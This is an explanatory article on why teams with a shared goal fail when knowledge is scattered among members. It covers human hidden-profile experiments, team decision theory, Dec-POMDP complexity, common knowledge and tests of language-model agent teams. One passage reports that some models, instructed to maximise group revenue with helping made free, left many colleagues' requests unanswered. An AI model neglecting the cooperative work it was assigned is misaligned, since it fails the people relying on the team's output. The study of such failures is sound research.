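# Epistemic coordination failures: why teams with a shared goal fail when each member knows something different

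## What it means for a team to fail over who knows what

An epistemic (knowledge-related) coordination failure occurs when the members of a team want the same outcome and have the skill to reach it, but miss it because of who among them knows what. For example, a night nurse learns of a patient's allergy but the morning surgeon never hears of it, or two engineers spend a weekend repairing the same fault because neither knows that the other has started.

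Psychologists have studied such failures in human groups since the 1980s. Many of the newest studies concern teams of language-model agents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to respond to text with text. A language-model agent is such a model working in steps. It reads its situation, takes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result, and then takes its next action.

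A team has a *shared goal* when its members rank the possible outcomes alike, as team-mates do when they win or lose a prize together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that wanting the same thing is not enough, because two people who both want a prize that only one can win are rivals.

*Private information* is what one member knows and the others do not. It often comes from the work itself. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robots with different sensors and coding agents that read different files because the codebase is too large for one agent to take in. A member's own habits can also be private information. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for making way for an ambulance (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian rule (pull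 over to the left). Both copies received the same description of the road, but the pair failed to clear it in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

*Partial observability* is the wider condition in which no member sees the whole state of the task, including what changes while the others work. A *message budget* is the number of messages a member may send. Experimenters impose this limit artificially, but it stands in for limits that real teams face, such as time, attention and the amount of text a model can process at once.

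### Three people and a house

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines are getting a house ready for a guest who arrives at six. Omar cooks dinner in the kitchen, Ines lights the boiler in the cellar, and Ruth makes up a bed in the bedroom. Each of them must stay out of one room: the kitchen for Ruth, the cellar for Omar, and the bedroom for Ines. All three know these rules and who is doing which job.

Each also knows one fact that the others do not. Ruth knows that the guest is allergic to nuts. Omar knows that the boiler lights only if someone opens the red valve first. Ines knows that the larger of the two beds has a broken frame. They work out of earshot, and each may send one short message to one person.

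Three messages are enough: Ruth tells Omar about the nuts, Omar tells Ines about the valve, and Ines tells Ruth about the bed. The plan needs no luck or cleverness, but it can still go wrong in several ways. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) names the following three together.

*Withheld information* is a fact that one member has and another needs, but that the first member sends too late or not at all. For example, Ruth plans to write to Omar after she finishes the bed. Nobody has asked her about food. By the time her message arrives, a walnut loaf has been in the oven for half an hour. The term covers both deliberate silence and oversight, which an observer who sees only the messages often cannot tell apart.

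Omar messages Ines in good time, asking her to follow the lighting instructions on the card above the bed. Ines may not enter the bedroom, so she cannot read the card, and Omar cannot send a second message to correct the first. His mistake is an *ignored partner constraint*, a request that overlooks what a partner can do, see or reach. He knew the rule about the bedroom but did not consider it when he wrote the message. He could have written "open the red valve first", which would also have been shorter.

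Ines remembers the broken bed and tells Omar. Omar has no bed to make, and he has already used his message, so he cannot pass the warning on to Ruth. A *misrouted message* is one that goes to the wrong recipient, is addressed to a recipient the sender cannot reach, or carries unimportant content.

The categories overlap. On a strict reading, Ines's mistake could also count as withheld information, because Ruth needed the fact about the bed and never got it. Any count of how often each failure occurs depends partly on how whoever is counting classifies such cases.

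### Stating what a partner knows, and acting on it

Every good message in the house depends on one person working out what another does not know. Psychologists call the ability to track what others know, believe and intend *theory of mind*. If someone asks Ruth whether Omar has heard about the allergy, she will say that he has not. This is *literal theory of mind*, the ability to state a partner's beliefs when asked. To write to Omar before he starts cooking, she needs *functional theory of mind*, the ability to act well on those beliefs without being asked.

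The pair of terms comes from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Position* that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure only the literal kind. Researchers testing people can usually assume that someone who predicts a partner's behaviour will also use the prediction, but they can't assume this of a language model. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. LLaMA-2 70B Chat, an openly available model from 2023, predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves correctly when asked. A player who simply beat each predicted move would have fallen about 0.12 points a round short of perfect play. The model's own play fell 0.86 points short, not far from the 1.00 for random play.

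Those scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform, but the lesson about method is less dated. A model's correct answer about its partner is weak evidence that it will use that answer when choosing its next action.

### Conflict, lack of skill and bad luck

A spoiled dinner looks the same from outside whatever the cause. Suppose Ruth dislikes Omar and would enjoy seeing his cooking go to waste. She again keeps the allergy to herself, but now a reminder or a second message would change nothing, because she does not want what he wants. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure *conflict* and reserve *miscoordination* for agents with the same goal. They note that people rarely share exactly the same goal, since even players on one team may care who scores, and that a shared goal is easier to arrange among AI agents, because a designer can give them all one objective.

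Or suppose that Ruth's message arrives in time, but Omar cannot cook anything without nuts. He lacks the skill to use what she told him, so better communication would not help.

Bad luck is harder to identify, because it depends on what the team could have known. If the guest is also allergic to celery and nobody in the house knows it, no choice of three messages would have made the soup safe. Good luck can also hide a failure, since Omar may happen to cook something without nuts and make Ruth's silence look harmless. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination as the gap between what a team achieved and the best it could have achieved. That measure excludes bad luck only if "the best" means the best plan available given what this team could observe and the messages it could send. Because chance can affect any single run, experimenters repeat the same task five or ten times before drawing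 a conclusion.

### The full-information baseline

To find out whether scattered knowledge caused a failure, researchers usually run the same task again with every member given all the facts. The score in that version is the *full-information baseline*. In the house example, an experimenter would hand all three people a sheet that lists the allergy, the valve and the broken bed. If Omar still bakes with walnuts, the problem is his cooking or his reading. If the three succeed with the sheet and fail without it, the scattering of the facts caused the failure. The celery allergy spoils both versions, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

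*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) makes this comparison on 65 decision problems. Each is a *hidden profile*, a group decision in which the facts that all members share favour a wrong option and the pooled facts favour the right one. An automatic generator produced 57 of the problems. The researchers selected these from 200 candidates because agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This screening selects problems that agents can rarely solve without exchanging facts, so the size of the gap is not an estimate of how often teams fail in ordinary work.

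Averaged over fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts scattered among their members were right 30.1% of the time. The groups' error rate was about 70%, but about 19 of those percentage points would have been there anyway, since the single agent was wrong that often even with all the facts.

The correction is larger for people. Li and colleagues tried three of the problems on human groups, whose members were right 38.5% of the time after discussion. People who had all the facts from the start were right only 60.4% of the time. So the scattering of facts explains about 22 of the roughly 62 points of error, and the difficulty of the problems accounts for the rest.

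The baseline cannot rule out a conflict of interest. If Ruth wanted the dinner to fail, she would keep quiet in the ordinary version, and the experimenter's sheet would supply what she withheld. The two scores would look the same as those from an honest lapse. Experimenters have to deal with motive separately, by paying or instructing the members as one team, and even that can leave doubt about motive. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents to maximise the group's revenue and made helping free, but some models still left many of their colleagues' requests unanswered.

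The method has a second gap. A member who starts with all the facts reads them once and decides, while a member of a real team needs the skill to follow a conversation, remember what came up ten turns ago and revise early guesses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much a conversation can lower a model's score even when it has no team. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving an arithmetic problem into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Scores fell by 39% on average across fifteen models, the newest from early 2025. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of the original score, so splitting the instructions did little harm by itself.

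One of their variants produced a gap that is especially hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. The user repeated every piece of the instructions in one last message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the reminder but well below the 93.0 it reached when it received everything at the start. Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to answers that models give too early and then keep relying on.

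Newer models still have the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where the user's request also changes during the conversation, models such as DeepSeek V3.2 lost up to about 30% of their single-turn accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss. A team of models could therefore fall short of its baseline, and later match it, without any change in how well its members keep track of what the others know.

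Some experiments add intermediate steps to the comparison. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model worked first alone with the whole map, then alone with two incomplete copies of it, each hiding about half of the squares, and finally with a copy of itself, each partner holding one of the incomplete maps. About a third of the models did significantly worse at the second step than at the first, even though they had no partner to misunderstand, so coordination failure cannot explain their whole drop from the first step to the last. Nearly every model did worse with a partner than at the second step, but that drop combines the effort of conversation with the difficulty of not knowing what the partner sees.

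Li and colleagues took the opposite approach to the same ambiguity, keeping the group discussion but forcing every agent to disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the problems, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The groups had done badly because facts went unshared, and discussion itself had done very little harm. Since the forced version presents all the facts together at the start, it cannot show how much damage comes from facts that arrive one at a time, which Laban and colleagues found so harmful.

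A full-information score can also set an unfair standard, because it ignores the time and messages that sharing takes. If the house held four vital facts and its occupants had three messages, even a perfect team would sometimes fall short of that score. Yadav and colleagues avoided this problem by writing a simple program and running it under the same rules as the models. The program requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits its work at once. It completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. That figure already includes the delay of asking and waiting, so the rules alone don't explain why a team scores lower.

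### What each kind of evidence can answer

Mathematical theory can establish the best result any team could reach, given limits on what its members see and say, and how hard it is to find a plan that reaches it. Learning how real teams behave takes experiments. Laboratory studies of people show whether groups pool their knowledge when an experimenter has decided who gets which fact. The card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, suits the narrower question of how much partners can convey with a hint and how well they understand each other's hints if they learned the game separately.

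In controlled tests of language-model agents, researchers can repeat a task many times and change one condition at a time. This can show them the step at which a team of models goes wrong, though only on tasks invented for the tests. Records of working teams show which failures happen outside the laboratory, but nobody reran the work with all the facts shared, so the cause remains a matter of judgement. Trials of remedies give more direct evidence of cause. If a team recovers when someone supplies the missing fact and changes nothing else, the lack of that fact probably caused the failure.

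## What theory says about acting on scattered knowledge

The mathematics of teams began in economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak started a step-by-step study of organisations with an especially simple kind, the team, whose members have the same interests but see different things and control different decisions. He and Roy Radner later developed this into *team decision theory*.

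In this theory, a planner sets the team's rules before anyone observes anything. As Pratt and Zeckhauser describe it, the planner considers what information the agents may receive, then specifies which messages each should send and which action each should take to get the best result for the team as a whole. The rules take the form "if you see this, do that", and nobody has a reason to break them because everyone shares the same goal.

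### What a message is worth

In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) state the problem with a few definitions. An *information structure* lists what each member will know in each possible state of the world. A *team decision function* specifies what each member will do given what that member knows. The *value of communication* is the expected payoff of the best decision function when members exchange messages, minus the expected payoff of the best one when they don't.

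Suppose a team has three members, A, B and C. B must open the right one of four cabinets, and C must enter the right one of two rooms. The team succeeds only if both choose correctly, and all eight combinations of cabinet and room are equally likely to be the right one. A knows both answers but can tell only one fact to one person.

With no message, the team succeeds with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If A tells B the cabinet, only C has to guess, and the probability rises to 1/2. If A tells C the room, B still has to guess among four cabinets, and the probability is 1/4. If A tells C the cabinet or B the room, neither can choose any better, and the probability stays at 1/8. Knowing the cabinet therefore raises the team's probability of success by 3/8, but only if B is the one who learns it.

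These figures assume that B and C learn only the literal content of a message. The team can do better if A and C agree beforehand that silence means the left-hand room. When the left-hand room is right, A tells B the cabinet, C hears nothing and goes left, and the team always succeeds. When the right-hand room is right, A tells C the room and B guesses the cabinet. The probability of success is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

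Such an agreement is a *convention*, an agreed or learned rule that gives a signal more meaning than its literal content. Hanabi players use conventions to convey more with each hint. A convention helps only if both sides know it. If A follows this one and C doesn't know it, C guesses whenever A is silent, and the probability falls to 3/8, which is lower than if A had told B the cabinet every time.

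A short message can sometimes be as useful to a team as a longer one. Groves and Radner modelled a resource manager who divides a scarce material among many factories, each run by a manager who knows two private numbers about its production. The resource manager announces a price that reflects the total supply, and each factory manager replies with the quantity they would want at that price. The team does exactly as well as it would if every factory manager sent both numbers, because the quantity combines them in the only way that matters for dividing the material. The team would do slightly better if everyone knew everything, but the share of the possible gain it misses shrinks towards zero as the number of factories grows. The exact result depends on a convenient quadratic formula for output, though Groves and Radner report approximate versions for other formulas.

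### A model of teams that act over time

The cabinet problem ends after each member makes one choice, but most teams act repeatedly and learn things along the way. The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or *Dec-POMDP*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines the model by seven elements, which the cabinet problem can illustrate.

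| Element | Meaning | In the cabinet problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | A, B and C |
| S | the possible states of the world | the eight combinations of cabinet and room, and a starting state |
| A | the actions open to each agent | A's possible messages, B's four cabinets, C's two rooms |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | the random draw of one combination at the start |
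| R | the reward, one number for the whole team | 1 if B and C both choose correctly, otherwise 0 |
| Ω | the observations each agent might receive | both answers for A; a message or silence for B and C |
| O | the probability of each set of observations, given the actions just taken and the state they led to | certainty that A's message reaches the person A sent it to |

A task also has a *horizon*, the number of steps before it ends, and the team tries to maximise its expected total reward over those steps. The model can represent a message as an action that changes what another agent observes, though the list has no separate item for messages. With only one agent, the model becomes an ordinary POMDP.

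A *policy* assigns an action to every sequence of observations that an agent might have had. The number of policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses one of three actions at each of four steps and makes one of two possible observations between steps. It takes its first action before observing anything, its second after one of two observations, its third after one of four sequences and its fourth after one of eight. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations with three options in each, so the agent has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

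Two such agents have about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of policies. A computer that scored a billion pairs a second would take about two and a half days to score them all. With a fifth step, each agent faces 31 situations and there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs, which would take the same computer about twelve trillion years.

### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

A lone agent has just as many policies to choose from, but it can choose one action at a time instead of comparing whole policies. Starting from the last step, it can work out how likely each state is for each sequence of observations and pick the best action, then do the same for the step before.

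This shortcut fails for two agents because B's best action depends on what C will do, and C's action depends on what C has seen, which B does not know. Changing C's rule for one situation can therefore change B's best rule for many others.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), based on work first presented in 2000, proves how much difficulty this adds. The question is whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward in a task with fewer steps than states. If a single agent sees the whole state, a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the question is *PSPACE-complete*, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

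With two or more agents, the question is *NEXP-complete*. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No polynomial-time method can therefore answer the question, and this result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues thought it very likely that every method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

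Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge grid can be filled with square tiles of given types, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the team task, each of two agents is shown a randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it without knowing where the other's square is. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if a tile is wrong for the grid's corner.

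The agents can be certain of never losing a point only if their policies amount to a complete and correct tiling, because each answer has to fit whatever square the partner might be looking at. Yet the task needs only 40 steps for a grid of more than a million squares, because the agents learn their positions one binary digit at a time.

The question is hard even when the team members have every fact between them. Bernstein and colleagues showed that it remains NEXP-complete for three or more agents even if their pooled observations always reveal the whole state. They proved this by taking a hard task for two agents and adding a third who sees everything but can neither speak nor affect what happens.

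### What free messages would change

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) added messages to a model of team decisions, where sending a message may reduce the team's reward. They proved that if messages don't reduce the reward, arrive instantly and without errors, and can carry everything an agent has just observed, then no strategy does better than sharing everything.

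Full sharing never lowers the best score a team can reach, because a team that shares everything can exactly copy the behaviour of any team whose members withhold facts or lie. Each member works out what it would have heard in the less open team and acts on that alone.

Once all the members have the same information, the planner can treat them as a single agent. The planning problem becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent with a partial view, and if the pooled observations reveal the whole state, the planner can solve it in polynomial time. If messages can carry a penalty of any size, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because the planner must also decide which facts are worth sending.

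The theorem assumes that members remember every message and use it perfectly. The language models that Laban and colleagues tested fell well short of that when given the same facts one turn at a time.

When sending messages has a downside, a team can also share too much. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents, tends to send unnecessary messages across a significant range of tasks. Earlier work had noted one case in which STEAM performed below the optimum and had treated it as an anomaly.

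### Knowing what a partner knows

A member who sends a fact may also need to know whether the partner has received it. Logicians write Kᵣ p for "Ruth knows that p". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines K for computers that exchange messages, but the definition works for people too. An agent knows p if p is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. On this definition, an agent knows only true things and knows everything that follows from what it has seen, however long the deduction.

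The operator can also apply to statements about what someone knows. In the house where Ruth makes the bed and Omar cooks, let p be the statement that the guest has a nut allergy. At first, Ruth knows about the allergy (Kᵣ p) and knows that Omar doesn't (Kᵣ ¬Kₒ p, where ¬ means "not"). Once Omar has read her message, he knows too (Kₒ p). Ruth knows that he knows (Kᵣ Kₒ p) only if she can be certain that he has read it.

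Halpern and Moses also define several ways in which a group can know something. A group has *distributed knowledge* of p if a person who knew everything its members know would know p. A team whose facts are complete but scattered has this kind of knowledge. E p means that everyone knows p, E² p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on up to Eᵏ p for k levels. *Common knowledge* of p means that Eᵏ p is true for every k.

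An old puzzle shows why the levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But as far as Alice knows, her own forehead could be clean, and then Bob would see no mud. She therefore does not know that Bob knows at least one of them is muddy, which means E is true but E² is false.

Their father now announces to both children that at least one of them is muddy, and keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. The announcement contained nothing they hadn't already seen, but without it they would go on answering no. Telling each of them privately would not have helped. With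 k muddy children, the same reasoning needs exactly k levels.

### The coordinated attack

In the *coordinated attack problem*, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, no finite number of levels is enough. Two generals are on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too.

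The eastern general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. It arrives, but the eastern general cannot know this and waits for an acknowledgement. The western general sends one, but cannot know whether it has arrived and waits for it to be acknowledged too.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough:

1. If no message arrives, the western general has not heard of the plan, and a joint attack is impossible.
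2. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but that some plan has the generals attack after k + 1.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived, and so would attack even if the enemy had captured the messenger.
4. The plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone. The other general must therefore attack too, even without the last message.
5. The last message was then unnecessary, and k messages were enough. This contradicts step 2, so k + 1 messages are not enough either.

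The step from k to k + 1 rules out one message, then two, then every larger number.

The levels of knowledge explain the result. Under a plan that guaranteed a joint attack, each attacking general would know that the other was attacking, know that the other knew this, and so on without end. In other words, the attack would be common knowledge. But each delivered message adds at most one level. *Common knowledge revisited*, by Halpern, Moses and others, states the general result that if delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them.

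The generals' difficulty comes from their demand for certainty. Suppose instead that the eastern general attacks regardless, and the western general attacks if the message arrives. If the enemy captures one messenger in a hundred, this plan fails once in a hundred attempts. If the eastern general sends three messengers whose risks are independent, it fails once in a million. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that messages can produce. These apply to actions that need to happen only within a fixed time of each other, or only eventually.

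### Almost common knowledge

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that accepting a small risk doesn't always help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players, Lizzi and Joanna, must each choose whether to wait or go. With probability 0.51, times are ordinary and both should wait. With probability 0.49, there is an opportunity and both should go.

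Only Lizzi learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer emails Joanna's, which confirms receipt. The computers then automatically confirm each other's confirmations until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1%. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

Suppose each player earns 2 if both make the right choice, loses 3 for going in ordinary times or going alone, and otherwise earns nothing.

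If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, times are ordinary, and she waits. Joanna also waits if her computer has sent nothing, because times are almost certainly ordinary, although a first message may have been lost.

Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message, so it has received no confirmation. Either her message was lost, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because Joanna's computer sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. If Lizzi's message was lost, Joanna is waiting. Lizzi is therefore more likely to lose 3 by going than to gain 2, so she waits even though she knows of the opportunity.

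Joanna faces the same odds when her computer has sent one message, and she also waits. The same argument applies to every higher number of messages. After a hundred messages, each player knows of the opportunity, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, yet both still wait. If the opportunity were common knowledge, both could go and earn 2 each.

These players, however, each count only their own losses, so they are not quite a team. Suppose instead that both care about their combined earnings, and agree that Lizzi will go whenever there is an opportunity and Joanna will go whenever she receives a message. If Lizzi gets no confirmation and goes, she may go alone. But if she waits, Joanna may go alone, and Lizzi now counts that loss too. Going then earns the pair about 0.5 on average, while waiting loses them about 1.5. Both therefore keep to the agreement, and they fail to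 coordinate only in the 1% of opportunities when the first message is lost.

A shared goal does not produce this agreement by itself. If each player expects the other to wait whatever happens, neither can improve the result by going. They have to agree on the better rule beforehand.

### When every member is right and the team is wrong

In the email game, Joanna may lack a fact she needs. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) distinguishes this problem from one in which each member's work passes every local check but the pieces do not fit together.

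According to Heng's theorem about missing facts, a decision maker can be sure of acting correctly only if, for everything it might observe, one action is correct in all the situations that fit that observation. If k situations look identical and each needs a different action, no method can guarantee a probability of success above 1/k. B, facing four cabinets with no message, is in this position with k = 4. However long B and C talk to each other, they will succeed only one time in eight, because neither has seen anything that bears on the answer.

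In a test published in November 2026, Heng gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol 40 logs, each recording 60 changes to a shared setting, and asked which version was current. When Heng hid the last entry, three answers were possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 of the 40 right, whether it reasoned for longer, worked as a planner and a verifier, or took a majority vote over five attempts. Guessing would give about 13. When the last entry was visible, or one sentence named the current version, the model got all 40 right.

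The theorem guarantees that no method can reliably beat chance here, so how models answer without the hidden entry is more informative than whether they beat chance. On 80 new logs with the entry hidden, Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6, while guessing would get about 27 right. In 76 of the 80 cases, Haiku answered as though the hidden entry had changed nothing, which was always wrong.

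Pieces can fail to fit together even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a work rota has two shifts and three rules: Ana and Ben must work the same shift, Ben and Carl must work the same shift, and Ana and Carl must work different shifts. Any two of them can satisfy their own rule, so three separate conversations can all end in agreement even though no rota satisfies all three rules. The conflict would show if all three wrote down the shifts they had chosen, but Heng points out that agents usually compare what each considers possible instead.

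An older theorem from database research shows that checks between pairs of members are enough to find any contradiction if the links between members who share responsibilities form a tree. A chain from planner to coder to tester is a tree, and so is a team in which everyone deals only with a coordinator who holds all the shared information. If the links form a loop, pairwise checks can miss a contradiction. Checking larger groups doesn't solve this in general, because for any fixed group size there is a contradiction that the checks would miss.

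Heng tested such loops with gpt-6-sol, using proposed matches between terms from different vocabularies for organising conferences. A chain of matches can wrongly imply that two distinct terms in the same vocabulary mean the same thing, even though each match looks reasonable. All 40 tasks contained a possible conflict like this. A single agent that saw all the proposed matches left no conflicts. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a conflict. Checking the whole network caught all nine, but checking each pair caught none.

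Repairing the conflicts was less successful. The agents removed 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, although nine removals would have been enough, and the overall accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Such conflicts also arise outside Heng's tests: they appeared in 23 of 45 networks of matches that automatic matching programs produced between 2018 and 2024.

A shared budget can fail in a similar way. If two members have 10 units between them and each checks only their own spending, each can spend 6 without noticing that the total exceeds 10. Heng gave gpt-6-sol teams a software task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. All five teams exceeded it, using 57 to 72 commands. When teams could see the running total, four out of five still exceeded the limit, though the median fell from 70 commands to 29. No team exceeded it when the software refused the twenty-first command, or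 when each member had a fixed quota.

Scattered knowledge explains the overspending in the first version better than in the second. A team that sees an up-to-date total can stop at 20 unless two members spend at the same moment. The four teams that went over with the total in view probably used that information poorly. The test used one model and only five runs in each condition, so it can't show how common that is.

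### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

Worst-case results do not predict which errors a team will make. Bernstein and colleagues designed the tiling task to be hard. The problem of Ruth, Omar and Ines also fits the Dec-POMDP model, but most people could solve it in a minute.

Special structure can also make a large problem easy. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's result for teams whose members each act once. If all the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the costs are quadratic, each member can act optimally by applying a linear formula to what they observe. Without such assumptions, even these one-step problems are *NP-hard*, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

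The best plan is also a poor guide to what people do. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports a study in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Only 10% chose the solution that is optimal under team theory. Few did any calculations, and the rest used rules of thumb that led to inefficient and sometimes inconsistent recommendations.

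Many practical tasks also need only a few levels of knowledge. Common knowledge is essential when members must act at exactly the same time and cannot risk acting alone, but most work allows some delay and a small chance of failure. Juneja and colleagues can set the number of levels in their household test, which lets them compare tasks that need more with tasks that need fewer. For dinner to be safe, Ruth needs two levels because she has to realise that Omar does not know about the allergy, while Omar needs only one because he just has to know about the allergy itself.

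## Laboratory experiments with human groups

Groups of people often fail at tasks about as simple as the one Ruth, Omar and Ines face. Psychologists can measure these failures in a laboratory, where they know what a group could have worked out by pooling everything its members knew.

### Four students and three candidates

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the first hidden-profile experiment, though the name came later. Groups of four university students had to agree on the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a hobby, a grade average or an opinion about dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated these attributes beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good attributes and four bad ones. B and C each had four good and four bad, so anyone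 who knew all the attributes had reason to choose A.

In some groups, every member read all 48 facts. In the others, each member read only 30, which the experimenters had picked to make A look weak. In some of these groups, the facts made B look best to all four members. In the rest, labelled "split groups" in the tables below, two members got facts that favoured B and two got facts that favoured C.

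| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| Each member's share when B looked best to all | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |
| Split groups: share of the two members leaning to B | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 0 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Split groups: share of the two members leaning to C | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 0 bad |

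Each of the four members read a different two of A's good attributes, so together they had all eight. All four read the same bad attributes of A. The experimenters warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. Members studied their descriptions, privately named a favourite, handed the descriptions back and wrote down what they remembered. Then they talked and reached a decision.

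| | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| B looked best to all | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Split groups | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Scattering the facts lowered the rate of good decisions by about 60 to 70 percentage points from the full-information baseline set by the groups that read everything. Discussion did not repair this, since support for A fell slightly in both kinds of group with scattered facts. Seven of those groups chose A, but each had at least two members who favoured A from the start, so their success is poor evidence that they pooled what they knew.

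After the discussion, members again wrote down what they remembered. They recalled more good points about the winner than before, but most members had already read those points. They recalled no more of the facts that only one member had at the start.

The experiment tests an especially bad case. Stasser and Titus also describe milder ones, in which scattered facts weaken each member's preference for the best option without reversing it. In these cases, a group will choose well by acting on its members' first impressions, even if nobody shares any information.

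### How chance can bury a fact

Stasser and Titus expected their result partly because of a simple probability argument. Suppose each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that only one member knows then comes up with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know goes unmentioned only if all four omit it, which has probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so it comes up with probability 0.76. This gap appears even if nobody hides anything or prefers familiar facts.

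In the groups where B looked best to everyone, members mention on average 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 of A's good attributes and 4 × 0.76 = 3.0 of its bad ones, compared with 3.0 good and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 bad for B. A therefore sounds slightly bad and B clearly good, although the full list puts A ahead by four attributes. If good and bad attributes count equally, A overtakes B only when each member mentions about two thirds of what they know.

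Larger groups should have more trouble. If each person who knows a fact has a 0.3 probability of mentioning it, a fact that everyone knows comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 94% of the time in a group of eight, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time in both. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone had.

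They also found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered than when everyone had them all. This figure could compare odds or probabilities, though researchers usually compare odds when they combine yes-or-no results. For problems that fully informed groups solve 80% of the time, groups with scattered facts would succeed about 33% of the time if the figure compares odds, and 10% if it compares probabilities. The success rates in the original experiment, 24% and 12%, fall between these two values.

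Chance explains why a shared fact has an advantage, but Stasser and Titus thought that members also selectively mention facts that support their own favourite. The memory tests are consistent with that idea but don't prove it, because people might remember good things about the winner either from hearing them in the discussion or from justifying a choice they had just made.

### Paying people to agree, and letting them keep their notes

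The students may have had different tastes. Even among those who read everything, a third preferred B or C before the discussion, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, removed this doubt by replacing the descriptions with plain ratings and paying every member of a group $1 for each positive rating of the candidate the group chose, minus 50 cents for each negative one. The best candidate had eight positive ratings and four negative ones, so it was worth $6 to each member, compared with $2 for the tempting alternative.

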